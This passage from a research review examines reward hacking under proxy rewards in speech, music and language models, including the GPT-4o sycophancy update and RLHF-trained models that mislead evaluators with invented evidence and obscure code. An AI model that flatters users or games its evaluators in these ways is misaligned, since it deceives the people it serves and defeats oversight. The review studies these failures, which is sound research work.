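Emotion2vec is also a poor guide to the emotion people hear. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The False Resonance*, asked five researchers which of two synthetic recordings better matched the emotion of a reference. In 400 cases where at least four of them agreed, the newer versions of emotion2vec made the same choice 52% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wording can influence the model's choice more than emotion does. In another test, the original emotion2vec chose between a recording with the right emotion but different words and one with the wrong emotion but the same words. On one dataset, it chose the right emotion only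 3.4% of the time.

DiffRO rewards a classifier's probabilities instead of the similarity of its internal representations, but the probabilities match listeners' judgements no better. In *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026), Tsai, Lin and colleagues found that comparisons based on class probabilities agreed with listeners 60% to 62% of the time. A judge they trained on 2,974 human comparisons reached 75%. The task was to match a reference recording, which is not quite the same as expressing a named emotion, and the team has not yet tested the judge as a reward.

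*HeyGen Voice* (2026) uses human choices more directly. It first trains the model with DPO on an automatic judge's preferences for expressiveness. A second round of DPO uses listeners' choices between the resulting outputs to correct the model where the judge and the listeners disagree.

### Long pauses in speech for older listeners

Optimising a learned reward can also exaggerate a style that people want in moderation. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to build a Cantonese voice for older adults. Because older adults tire quickly when comparing many recordings, the researchers asked healthcare professionals to record 125 texts twice, once as if speaking to an older adult and once neutrally, in the style of a news broadcast. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model to score the speech for older adults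 above the neutral speech.

The team fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 on the expert recordings and then trained it with GRPO. The reward combined the expert score with a syllable-accuracy score, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 applied throughout. Eight people aged 66 to 83 rated ten sentences from each system.

| System | Silence (s) | Total length (s) | Syllable errors (%) | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
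| Expert recordings | 5.43 | 19.27 | 13.79 | 3.45 |
| Fine-tuned model | 5.42 | 19.62 | 9.93 | 3.55 |
| GRPO, original reward model | 11.51 | 27.62 | 11.58 | 2.70 |
| GRPO, revised reward model, stage 1 | 5.95 | 20.60 | 8.27 | 3.54 |
| GRPO, revised reward model, stage 2 | 5.36 | 19.62 | 7.54 | 3.78 |

GRPO with the original reward model doubled the amount of silence, and ratings fell by 0.85 points, far more than the margins of error. Han and colleagues conclude that the voice exaggerated the experts' slow delivery. The reward model had compared slow expert speech only with neutral speech, so nothing in its training showed that pauses could be too long. Neither the KL penalty nor the reward for accurate syllables prevented the failure, and syllable errors also rose.

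In one example, the original reward model scored an expert's recording at 2.668 and two generated versions at 3.496 and 3.67. Han and colleagues map these scores to between 0 and 1 before using them, which gives 0.935, 0.971 and 0.975. GRPO can still learn from differences this small.

The team repeatedly trained the voice, collected its outputs and labelled some of them as worse than the expert recordings but better than the neutral speech. They then retrained the reward model on the enlarged set. The retrained model gave the two generated versions lower scores, and the long pauses disappeared.

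This first stage only returned the ratings to the level of the fine-tuned model. The second stage added 5,000 sentences that the experts had not recorded. The reward model learned from its own rankings of outputs for these sentences, comparing those with similar syllable error rates, so this stage added no human judgements. The final voice scored 3.78, and Han and colleagues report that its lead over every other system was statistically significant. But there were only eight listeners, so its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is much less certain than the removal of the long pauses.

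## Music generation trained on automatic evaluators

A text-to-music model turns a caption, such as "gentle piano with light drums", into a recording. Its reward can't come from a transcript, as in speech synthesis, or from a clean original, as in noise removal. Tastes in music also differ widely. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) judged 156 pairs of generated clips that users had already compared, and agreed with those users only 60% of the time.

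MusicRL was the first music generator trained on human feedback. A Google DeepMind team trained an existing model, MusicLM, on automatic scores for caption match and sound quality, and then on a reward model fitted to 300,000 choices by users. Raters preferred the final model to MusicLM in 87% of the comparisons that were not ties. Over-optimisation still occurred when the team trained on sound quality alone, with the user-preference score beginning to fall after about 10,000 steps. Too much training on user preference sharply reduced caption match. Later projects have combined several automatic rewards, as *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) does, or scored whole sets of clips instead of single ones.

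### What CLAP, SongEval and Audiobox measure

CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) scores how well a recording matches a caption. One network converts the recording into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. Training makes the two lists more similar for matching recordings and captions and less similar for mismatched ones. *CLAP* (2022) used 128,000 pairs of recordings and captions. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. *Human-CLAP* (2025) describes the score's agreement with human perception as unclear. In *RELATE* (2025), a predictor trained on people's ratings of relevance tracked those ratings better than two versions of CLAP did, and the gap was especially large for music.

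*SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents models that predict how musicians would rate a song. Sixteen musically trained annotators rated 2,399 songs, nearly all AI-generated, from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, naturalness of vocal breathing and phrasing, clarity of structure, and overall musicality. The best model's scores had a correlation of about 0.91 with the musicians' ratings on songs it had not seen.

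Meta's Audiobox-Aesthetics scores speech, music and other sounds. Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (*Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, 2025) trained it on 97,000 clips that people had rated from 1 to 10 for production quality, production complexity (the number of components in the sound), enjoyment, and usefulness to someone making content. The training data contained no synthetic audio. On a test set of mostly generated music, its four scores correlated with listeners' overall ratings at between 0.25 and 0.53.

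Neither SongEval nor Audiobox takes the caption as input, so a beautiful string quartet gets the same score whether the user asked for a string quartet or heavy metal.

The evaluators' scores tend to agree on ordinary generated songs. Yao and colleagues found correlations of 0.41 to 0.66 between Audiobox's four scores and the musicians' ratings that SongEval predicts. A developer who looked only at such songs might expect training on one evaluator to raise the other's scores too.

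### One evaluator at a time as the reward

In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington trained MusicGen-small, an open 300-million-parameter model that generates audio tokens one after another. The training prompts were 4,416 captions from MusicCaps, a collection of expert-written descriptions of music. For each caption, the original model generated six clips, and one evaluator ranked them. The researchers paired each of the two best clips with each of the two worst, then trained the model on these preference pairs with DPO.

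They did this three times, with a different evaluator each time, and scored the trained models on 553 new captions. The table shows the change from the untrained model, whose scores were about 0.23 for CLAP, 2.23 for SongEval and 6.50 for Audiobox. The SongEval score is the average of its five ratings, and the Audiobox score is the average of its four.

| Evaluator that ranked the clips | Change in CLAP | Change in SongEval | Change in Audiobox |
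|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | +0.0129 (+6%) | +0.0510 (+2%) | −0.1871 (−3%) |
| SongEval | +0.0054 (+2%) | +0.1951 (+9%) | −0.3453 (−5%) |
| Audiobox | −0.0186 (−8%) | −0.0529 (−2%) | +0.5842 (+9%) |

Each run raised the metric it trained on and lowered at least one other. Training on CLAP also raised SongEval, and vice versa, but Audiobox conflicted with both.

Wang, Yang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with reward hacking, but they did not run a listening test on these models. The experiment shows that the evaluators' scores diverge under optimisation, but not that the music got worse. SongEval's scores are also doubtful here because it was trained on songs that averaged three and a half minutes, whereas MusicGen's clips lasted eight seconds, too short for the clarity of verses and choruses to mean much.

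The same procedure had almost no effect on ACE-Step v1, a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters. No Audiobox score changed by more than 0.01, and the runs trained on CLAP and SongEval each slightly lowered the metric they trained on. DPO needs the probability of each output, which MusicGen provides exactly but ACE-Step does not. The team estimated it roughly from how well ACE-Step removes noise from each clip at a single stage of generation, and they suspect that this estimate partly explains the weak result.

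### A rubric with seven qualities

The team's alternative was to have an audio-language model, which takes both recordings and text as input and answers in text, score each clip on seven qualities from 0 to 10. The reward is a weighted average:

reward = 0.25 · (caption match) + 0.15 · (style and instruments + structure and ending + production quality) + 0.10 · (melody + rhythm + overall musicality).

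Under this formula, a gain in production quality can lower the reward when caption match falls. If production quality rises from 6 to 10 while caption match falls from 8 to 5, the first change adds 0.60 to the reward and the second subtracts 0.75, for a net loss of 0.15.

The team tried three open models as judges: Music Flamingo, which specialises in music, and the more general Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni. None needed further training. In three runs, one per judge, the team ranked MusicGen's clips by the judge's rubric score instead of by a single evaluator. All three metrics, none of which was part of the reward, rose in every run.

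Wang, Yang and colleagues credit the breadth of the rubric, but the gains were very small. The largest improvement in Audiobox was 0.035, about a sixteenth of the gain from training on Audiobox itself, and the largest improvement in SongEval was 0.022. The experiment used the same optimiser throughout but did not control how far each model moved from its starting point. In the text experiments by Gao and colleagues, mild optimisation of a flawed proxy raised true quality. Similarly, in MusicRL, training on sound quality alone at first raised caption match from 0.58 to 0.61. A run on CLAP or Audiobox that stopped much earlier might therefore have improved all three metrics too. Comparing the models at equal KL divergence would help to show whether the rubric is a better reward or just changes the model less.

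### Judges whose scores misled

For ACE-Step, the team then replaced DPO with DiffusionNFT, a method designed for diffusion models. In each of 125 updates, the current model generated four clips for each of eight captions. As in GRPO, each update reinforced clips that scored above the average for their caption.

The judges scored clips in two ways. With joint prompting, the judge received all seven questions at once. With separate prompting, it received each question in its own conversation, which takes seven times as many calls. The table gives each change as a percentage of the untrained ACE-Step's score, which was 0.22 for CLAP, 1.96 for SongEval and 6.32 for Audiobox.

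| Judge | Prompting | Change in CLAP | Change in SongEval | Change in Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Flamingo | joint | −18% | −11% | −15% |
| Music Flamingo | separate | +6% | +3% | +3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | joint | −26% | +61% | +14% |
| Qwen2-Audio | separate | −34% | +31% | +8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | joint | +4% | +1% | +7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | separate | +8% | +5% | +5% |

With joint prompting, Music Flamingo gave the same score for all seven qualities on more than 98% of clips. The model trained on those scores improved on all seven qualities as scored by Music Flamingo, but got worse on every outside metric, with Audiobox down by about 15%.

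The identical scores reduced the rubric to a single number, which Wang, Yang and colleagues treat as the explanation for the harm. That explanation is incomplete, because a single number that tracked overall quality would still have been a usable reward. The score must also have ranked clips badly, at least among those that training came to favour. Joint scores from Music Flamingo had not harmed MusicGen in this way, although that experiment used an earlier, shorter prompt and a different optimiser.

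Separate prompting fixed the reward only temporarily. In a longer run of 200 updates, the checkpoints from updates 50 and 100 did better on the three outside metrics than those from updates 150 and 200, while Music Flamingo's score kept rising.

Qwen2-Audio's failure is harder to notice because both of its runs produced larger gains in SongEval and Audiobox than any other judge, including a 61% rise in SongEval with joint prompting. But CLAP, the only one of the three metrics that uses the caption, fell by 26% with joint prompting and 34% with separate prompting. The team suggests that the reward favoured generic polish over following the caption. Caption match made up a quarter of the rubric's weight, so including a quality in a rubric does not guarantee that the judge can measure it.

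Anyone who had checked only SongEval and Audiobox would have picked Qwen2-Audio as the best judge. The same gap weakens a more favourable result in *MuseCritic* (2026), which used GRPO to train a song generator on a reward model that predicts SongEval's five ratings. The generator improved on all five SongEval ratings and all four Audiobox scores, but the reward model had been trained to predict the SongEval ratings, and none of the nine measures compares the song with the user's request.

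### Tempo, key and instruments

Software can measure some properties of music directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained ACE-Step to follow requests for a tempo, a key or particular instruments, once with a rubric scored by Qwen3-Omni as the reward and once with a direct measurement.

For tempo, a beat tracker estimates the beats per minute (BPM) of the clip. If the estimate is e BPM away from the request, the reward is

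exp(−0.058 · max(0, e − 5)),

so an error of up to 5 BPM earns the full 1.0 and an error of 17 BPM earns 0.5. For key, the reward is 1 if a key detector finds exactly the requested one of 24 keys, and 0 otherwise. For instruments, a tagger estimates how strongly each of five instruments is present, and the reward depends on how far the requested ones exceed the strongest of the others. The table gives the highest score that each model reached on new prompts during training.

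| Task | Untrained | Direct reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo score | 0.27 | 0.555 | 0.353 |
| Correct key | 4.4% | 12.6% | 4.8% |
| Instrument score | 0.414 | 0.592 | 0.443 |

Training on the rubric produced about a quarter of the direct reward's gain for tempo, a sixth for instruments and none for key, where random guessing would be right 4.2% of the time. The rubric score rose in all three tasks. A check before training had already shown that Qwen3-Omni's ratings did not distinguish clips in the requested key from clips in another. According to the appendix, the team did not train configurations that failed this check, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment on key.

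The comparison is biased towards the direct reward because the same software supplied that reward and scored the results. A second beat tracker or key detector would have shown how much of the gain was real, as the second kana recogniser did for Japanese speech. The team also writes that the doubled tempo score means roughly twice as many clips fell within 5 BPM of the requested tempo, but clips outside that range earn partial credit, so the number within it may not have doubled.

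The direct-reward runs also got worse after their best point. The tempo score fell from 0.555 after 40 updates to 0.500 after 60. This score was itself the reward, so a gap between reward and measurement can't explain the drop. Unstable training or overfitting to the training prompts is more likely.

### The listening test

People heard only one of the trained models, the ACE-Step model trained on separate scores from Qwen3-Omni. For each of 40 captions, the team generated one 30-second clip with this model and another with ACE-Step without this training, and listeners chose the clip they preferred overall. Seven listeners made 52 judgments and preferred the trained model in 36 (69%).

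Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains are audible, but the evidence supports this only weakly. A sign test gives p = 0.008, but it treats the 52 judgments as independent, although only seven listeners made them. The 95% interval, which allows for differences between listeners and between captions, is 48% to 89%, which includes an even split. According to the paper, each listener also rated between 10 and 40 pairs, which would give at least 70 judgments, not 52.

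The listeners gave only an overall preference, so the test does not show whether they noticed a better match to the caption. The test also does not check the failures, and nobody has established that people would dislike the Qwen2-Audio models or the MusicGen model trained on Audiobox.

### Scores as an input to the generator

A developer can also train the generator with each clip's score as an extra input, then request a high score when generating music. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with TuneJury, a network trained on human preferences between about 22,000 pairs of music clips. The task was instrumental music, but the generator learned to add voice-like sounds, which raised the score because TuneJury partly responds to singing.

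The team compared the generated music with real instrumental recordings using Fréchet audio distance, which measures how far apart two collections of clips are in CLAP's representation of audio. The distance was 0.515 when TuneJury had scored the full recordings and 0.337 when it had scored versions with the vocals removed. The generator still produced occasional traces of a voice after this change, so the team ran every finished clip through vocal-removal software three times.

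Tjandra and colleagues used a similar method, writing Audiobox's production-quality score into the text prompt, and had people judge the results at several requested scores. In music, requesting the median score in the training data beat the ordinary model by 29 percentage points (wins minus losses). The lead rose to 46 points at the 75th percentile and fell to 25 at the 90th, with margins of error of about 8 points. A second version of the experiment, with finer steps between scores, produced the same rise and fall. In speech, the lead kept growing up to the 90th percentile. The published results include the requested scores but not the achieved scores, so it is unclear whether listeners disliked music with very high scores or the model handled such requests badly.

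### Selecting outputs without training

In *SCORE*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-n sampling to a sound generator, using 944 AudioCaps captions that describe everyday sounds, not specifically music. They selected clips by CLAP score, by Audiobox's production quality score, or by both.

The held-out evaluator was AQAScore, the probability that an audio-language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether a clip contains what the caption describes. The margins are standard deviations over three runs.

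| Clip selected by | CLAP | Production quality | AQAScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.65 | 5.73 | 90.05 ± 0.47 |
| CLAP | 0.72 | 5.81 | 91.57 ± 1.36 |
| Production quality | 0.67 | 6.32 | 89.49 ± 0.45 |
| Both | 0.71 | 6.21 | 91.43 ± 0.24 |

Selecting by production quality raised CLAP slightly but lowered AQAScore by 0.56 points. Jung and colleagues call this evidence of "verifier hacking", their term for a loss of performance from relying too heavily on one score. It is a weak example, because the drop is only slightly larger than the variation between runs and no people listened to the clips. But it shows why two measures of caption match are better than one, since the match would have appeared to improve if only CLAP had been used.

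To select by both scores, the team first put them on a common scale. CLAP scores lie between 0 and 1 and production quality between 0 and 10, so a plain sum would mostly follow production quality. SCORE subtracts each score's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives z, and then computes

reward = α · z(CLAP) + (1 − α) · z(production quality).

With α = 0.5, selection kept most of the gain in both scores, and AQAScore rose as well.

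Selecting outputs by CLAP did no visible harm in *TangoFlux* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024), another system for general sounds. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 15, CLAP increased from 0.480 to 0.502, and the distance from real recordings stayed at about 75. Training on CLAP was riskier. When Hung and colleagues ranked clips by CLAP and trained on the same preference pairs for five rounds, the CLAP score peaked in the second round and ended below its first-round level. When they generated new pairs for each round, the score kept rising until the fourth.

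## Language models trained on human approval

Human approval is a proxy reward, just as an automatic score is, because people can like an answer that is false or bad for them. The best-known result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. According to the longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

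OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, had its own experts talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like the new version. But thumbs ratings are one of the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests, and the model had been trained partly on thumbs ratings. The A/B test was therefore not a fully held-out evaluator, and a model that had learned to attract approval with flattery would have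 done well on it.

Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the experts' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well.

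By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two accounts of the cause, the second more tentative than the first. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, states that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second account, published three days later, gives an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought that thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases,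 but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The accounts are good evidence that OpenAI changed the reward, that its tests did not detect the problem, and that its experts had doubts. The role of the thumbs ratings remains a conjecture, because OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update and no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. The conjecture is plausible, since adding a term to a combined reward reduces the relative influence of the other terms even if nobody changes their weights.

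OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about personality, reliability or deception block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, though possibly a better one than an immediate thumbs-up.

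### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

Flattery and bad advice are hard to score objectively. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by using tasks with known answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training on a reward derived from human judgments.

In the first task, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

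In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Python programs for difficult problems. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was set to 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. True correctness required passing all the tests, 34 on average. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

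Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then judged the answers about passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reward training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and counted an answer as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

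| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts (%) | Wrong answers approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares answers to the same questions. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three experiments. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

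The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Each additional approval adds a wrong verdict if the answer is wrong and removes one if it is correct. If correctness stayed exactly level, the increase in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the rises in approval and in wrong verdicts. For programs that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.4 points, so practically all of the additional approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model for passages, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved correct answers fell by 4.8.

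Evaluators did not become less careful. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540 before training, and used the full three minutes for passages both before and after training. The effect was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more errors once the model had been trained, depending on the experiment. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the harm came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

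The trained model's arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. The trained coding model wrote more tangled programs with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

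In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimisation exploited differences between a proxy and its simulated judge, so the judge's score eventually fell. Human approval rose with the proxy in Wen and colleagues' experiments because training exploited weaknesses that the proxy and evaluators shared. Asking people to check the final outputs would not have revealed this exploitation.

The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People who rate quickly work under similar conditions, but careful reviewers do not. The models were also small and are now old.

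### Evidence from later models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the same combination of higher ratings and worse answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

For models in everyday use, the evidence is observational. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The most common severe type, a potential to distort beliefs, occurred in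 fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

These ratings do not prove that people approved of the answers because of their harmful parts. Such conversations are most common in personal areas such as relationships, where people may rate answers more generously anyway. But the team also gave synthetic prompts to a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the model did not reliably score the more harmful answers lower.

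### How raters reward agreement

The preference data behind these rewards contains a measurable bias towards agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

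P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A shows more of feature i, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if there is no difference. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature counts. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is a weighted sum of features.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points (a weight of about 0.24), so the raters' bias towards agreement was modest. They also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

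Optimisation can make a modest bias much larger. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.24 multiplies an answer's odds by exp(2.4), or about 11. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with excessive length as surface features that are easier to produce than a better answer.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Suppose the reference model agrees with probability p. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the odds of agreement after training are

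p/(1 − p) · M_agree/M_correct,

where M_agree and M_correct are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers and its correcting answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M_agree is larger. Under weak optimisation, this usually means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring answers matter most.

For example, suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every correcting answer has a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of −0.2, and one in ten is so persuasive that it gets 0.8. Correcting answers have the higher average reward. At β = 1, agreement falls to 19%, but at β = 0.2 it rises to 59%.

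The bias in the rewards comes from the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, the difference in average reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user equals the average log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

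This variation between prompts may help to explain Sharma, Tong and colleagues' mixed results with the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot. In one test, they attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet and checked whether the model repeated the mistake. It did so less often under best-of-n selection with up to 32 answers, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts. Praise for arguments that the user liked also increased during reinforcement learning.

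### Errors by raters and errors by the reward model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions to compare people with the Claude 2 reward model. For each, they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction in 95% of cases. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

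Crowdworkers also usually preferred a correction with an explanation to an answer that agreed with the misconception, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. Raters therefore cannot always tell which answer is true, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix that part of the problem.

The reward model also made avoidable errors. A model instructed to be sycophantic produced 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and the answer that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest was sycophantic for about 75% of them. A selector that always preferred truthful answers would have chosen a sycophantic one for only about 25%, so for about half of the misconceptions the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. It chose truthful answers more often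 when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation it was scoring, so it could distinguish truth from agreement better than its ordinary scores indicated.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people may favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs ratings in ChatGPT are especially risky to use as a reward, since users rate the answers to their own messages.

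### Sycophancy before reward training

Some sycophancy comes from training before reinforcement learning. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in the model at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for its origin by testing 13 saved versions of open models with multiple-choice questions. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and ranged from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished chatbots.

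Every base model shifted towards B when a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" preceded the question. Deference isn't needed to explain much of this shift, since a sentence that only mentioned B as one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

The tendency to give way to an objection has a different origin. After each model answered, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the finished chatbots abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had been least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most certain of.

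This sycophantic behaviour was present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 model and increased it in OLMo 2. Training on approval is therefore not the only source of sycophancy, and it does not always make it worse.

Preference training can increase sycophancy even without human raters. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one under pressure from the user. For OLMo 3, a newer open model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Almost all the preference pairs came from two automatic procedures. One used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the other always labelled a large model's answer as preferred and a much smaller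 model's answer as rejected.

The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from these two models, the rate of giving in reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Yet they found no examples in the data of a model wrongly giving in to a user, and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The training had passed on a difference between the two models that was not visible in individual answers.

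All these experiments count changed answers to factual questions, a narrower behaviour than the flattery of the GPT-4o update. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise sycophancy research for not examining how people perceive the answers.

### A verbal habit that spread

Rewards can also have side effects outside the setting where developers apply them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

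OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI does not say whether human ratings contributed to this reward, so this case is not evidence of rater bias.

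OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. During training, however, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred, and suggests that later training reinforced it by reusing the model's own outputs as examples. OpenAI found many such words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

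In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never included the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

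## Loss of variety and of calibrated confidence in preference-trained models

The word "goblin" is harmless in one chatbot answer, but it became a problem for OpenAI because it kept recurring, which no one can see from a single answer. Variety and calibration are both properties of a model's whole distribution of outputs. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, whether it states that confidence in words or implies it by the probability it assigns to the answer.

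Most rewards score one output at a time, and training raises the average score. Suppose ten jokes each earn a reward of 0.8. A model that tells all ten equally often averages 0.8, and so does a model that always tells the same one. Training with a KL penalty should keep the jokes in their original proportions, because outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds. But the proportions change if raters slightly prefer some of the jokes for reasons unrelated to quality.

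### How a preference for typical text sharpens a model

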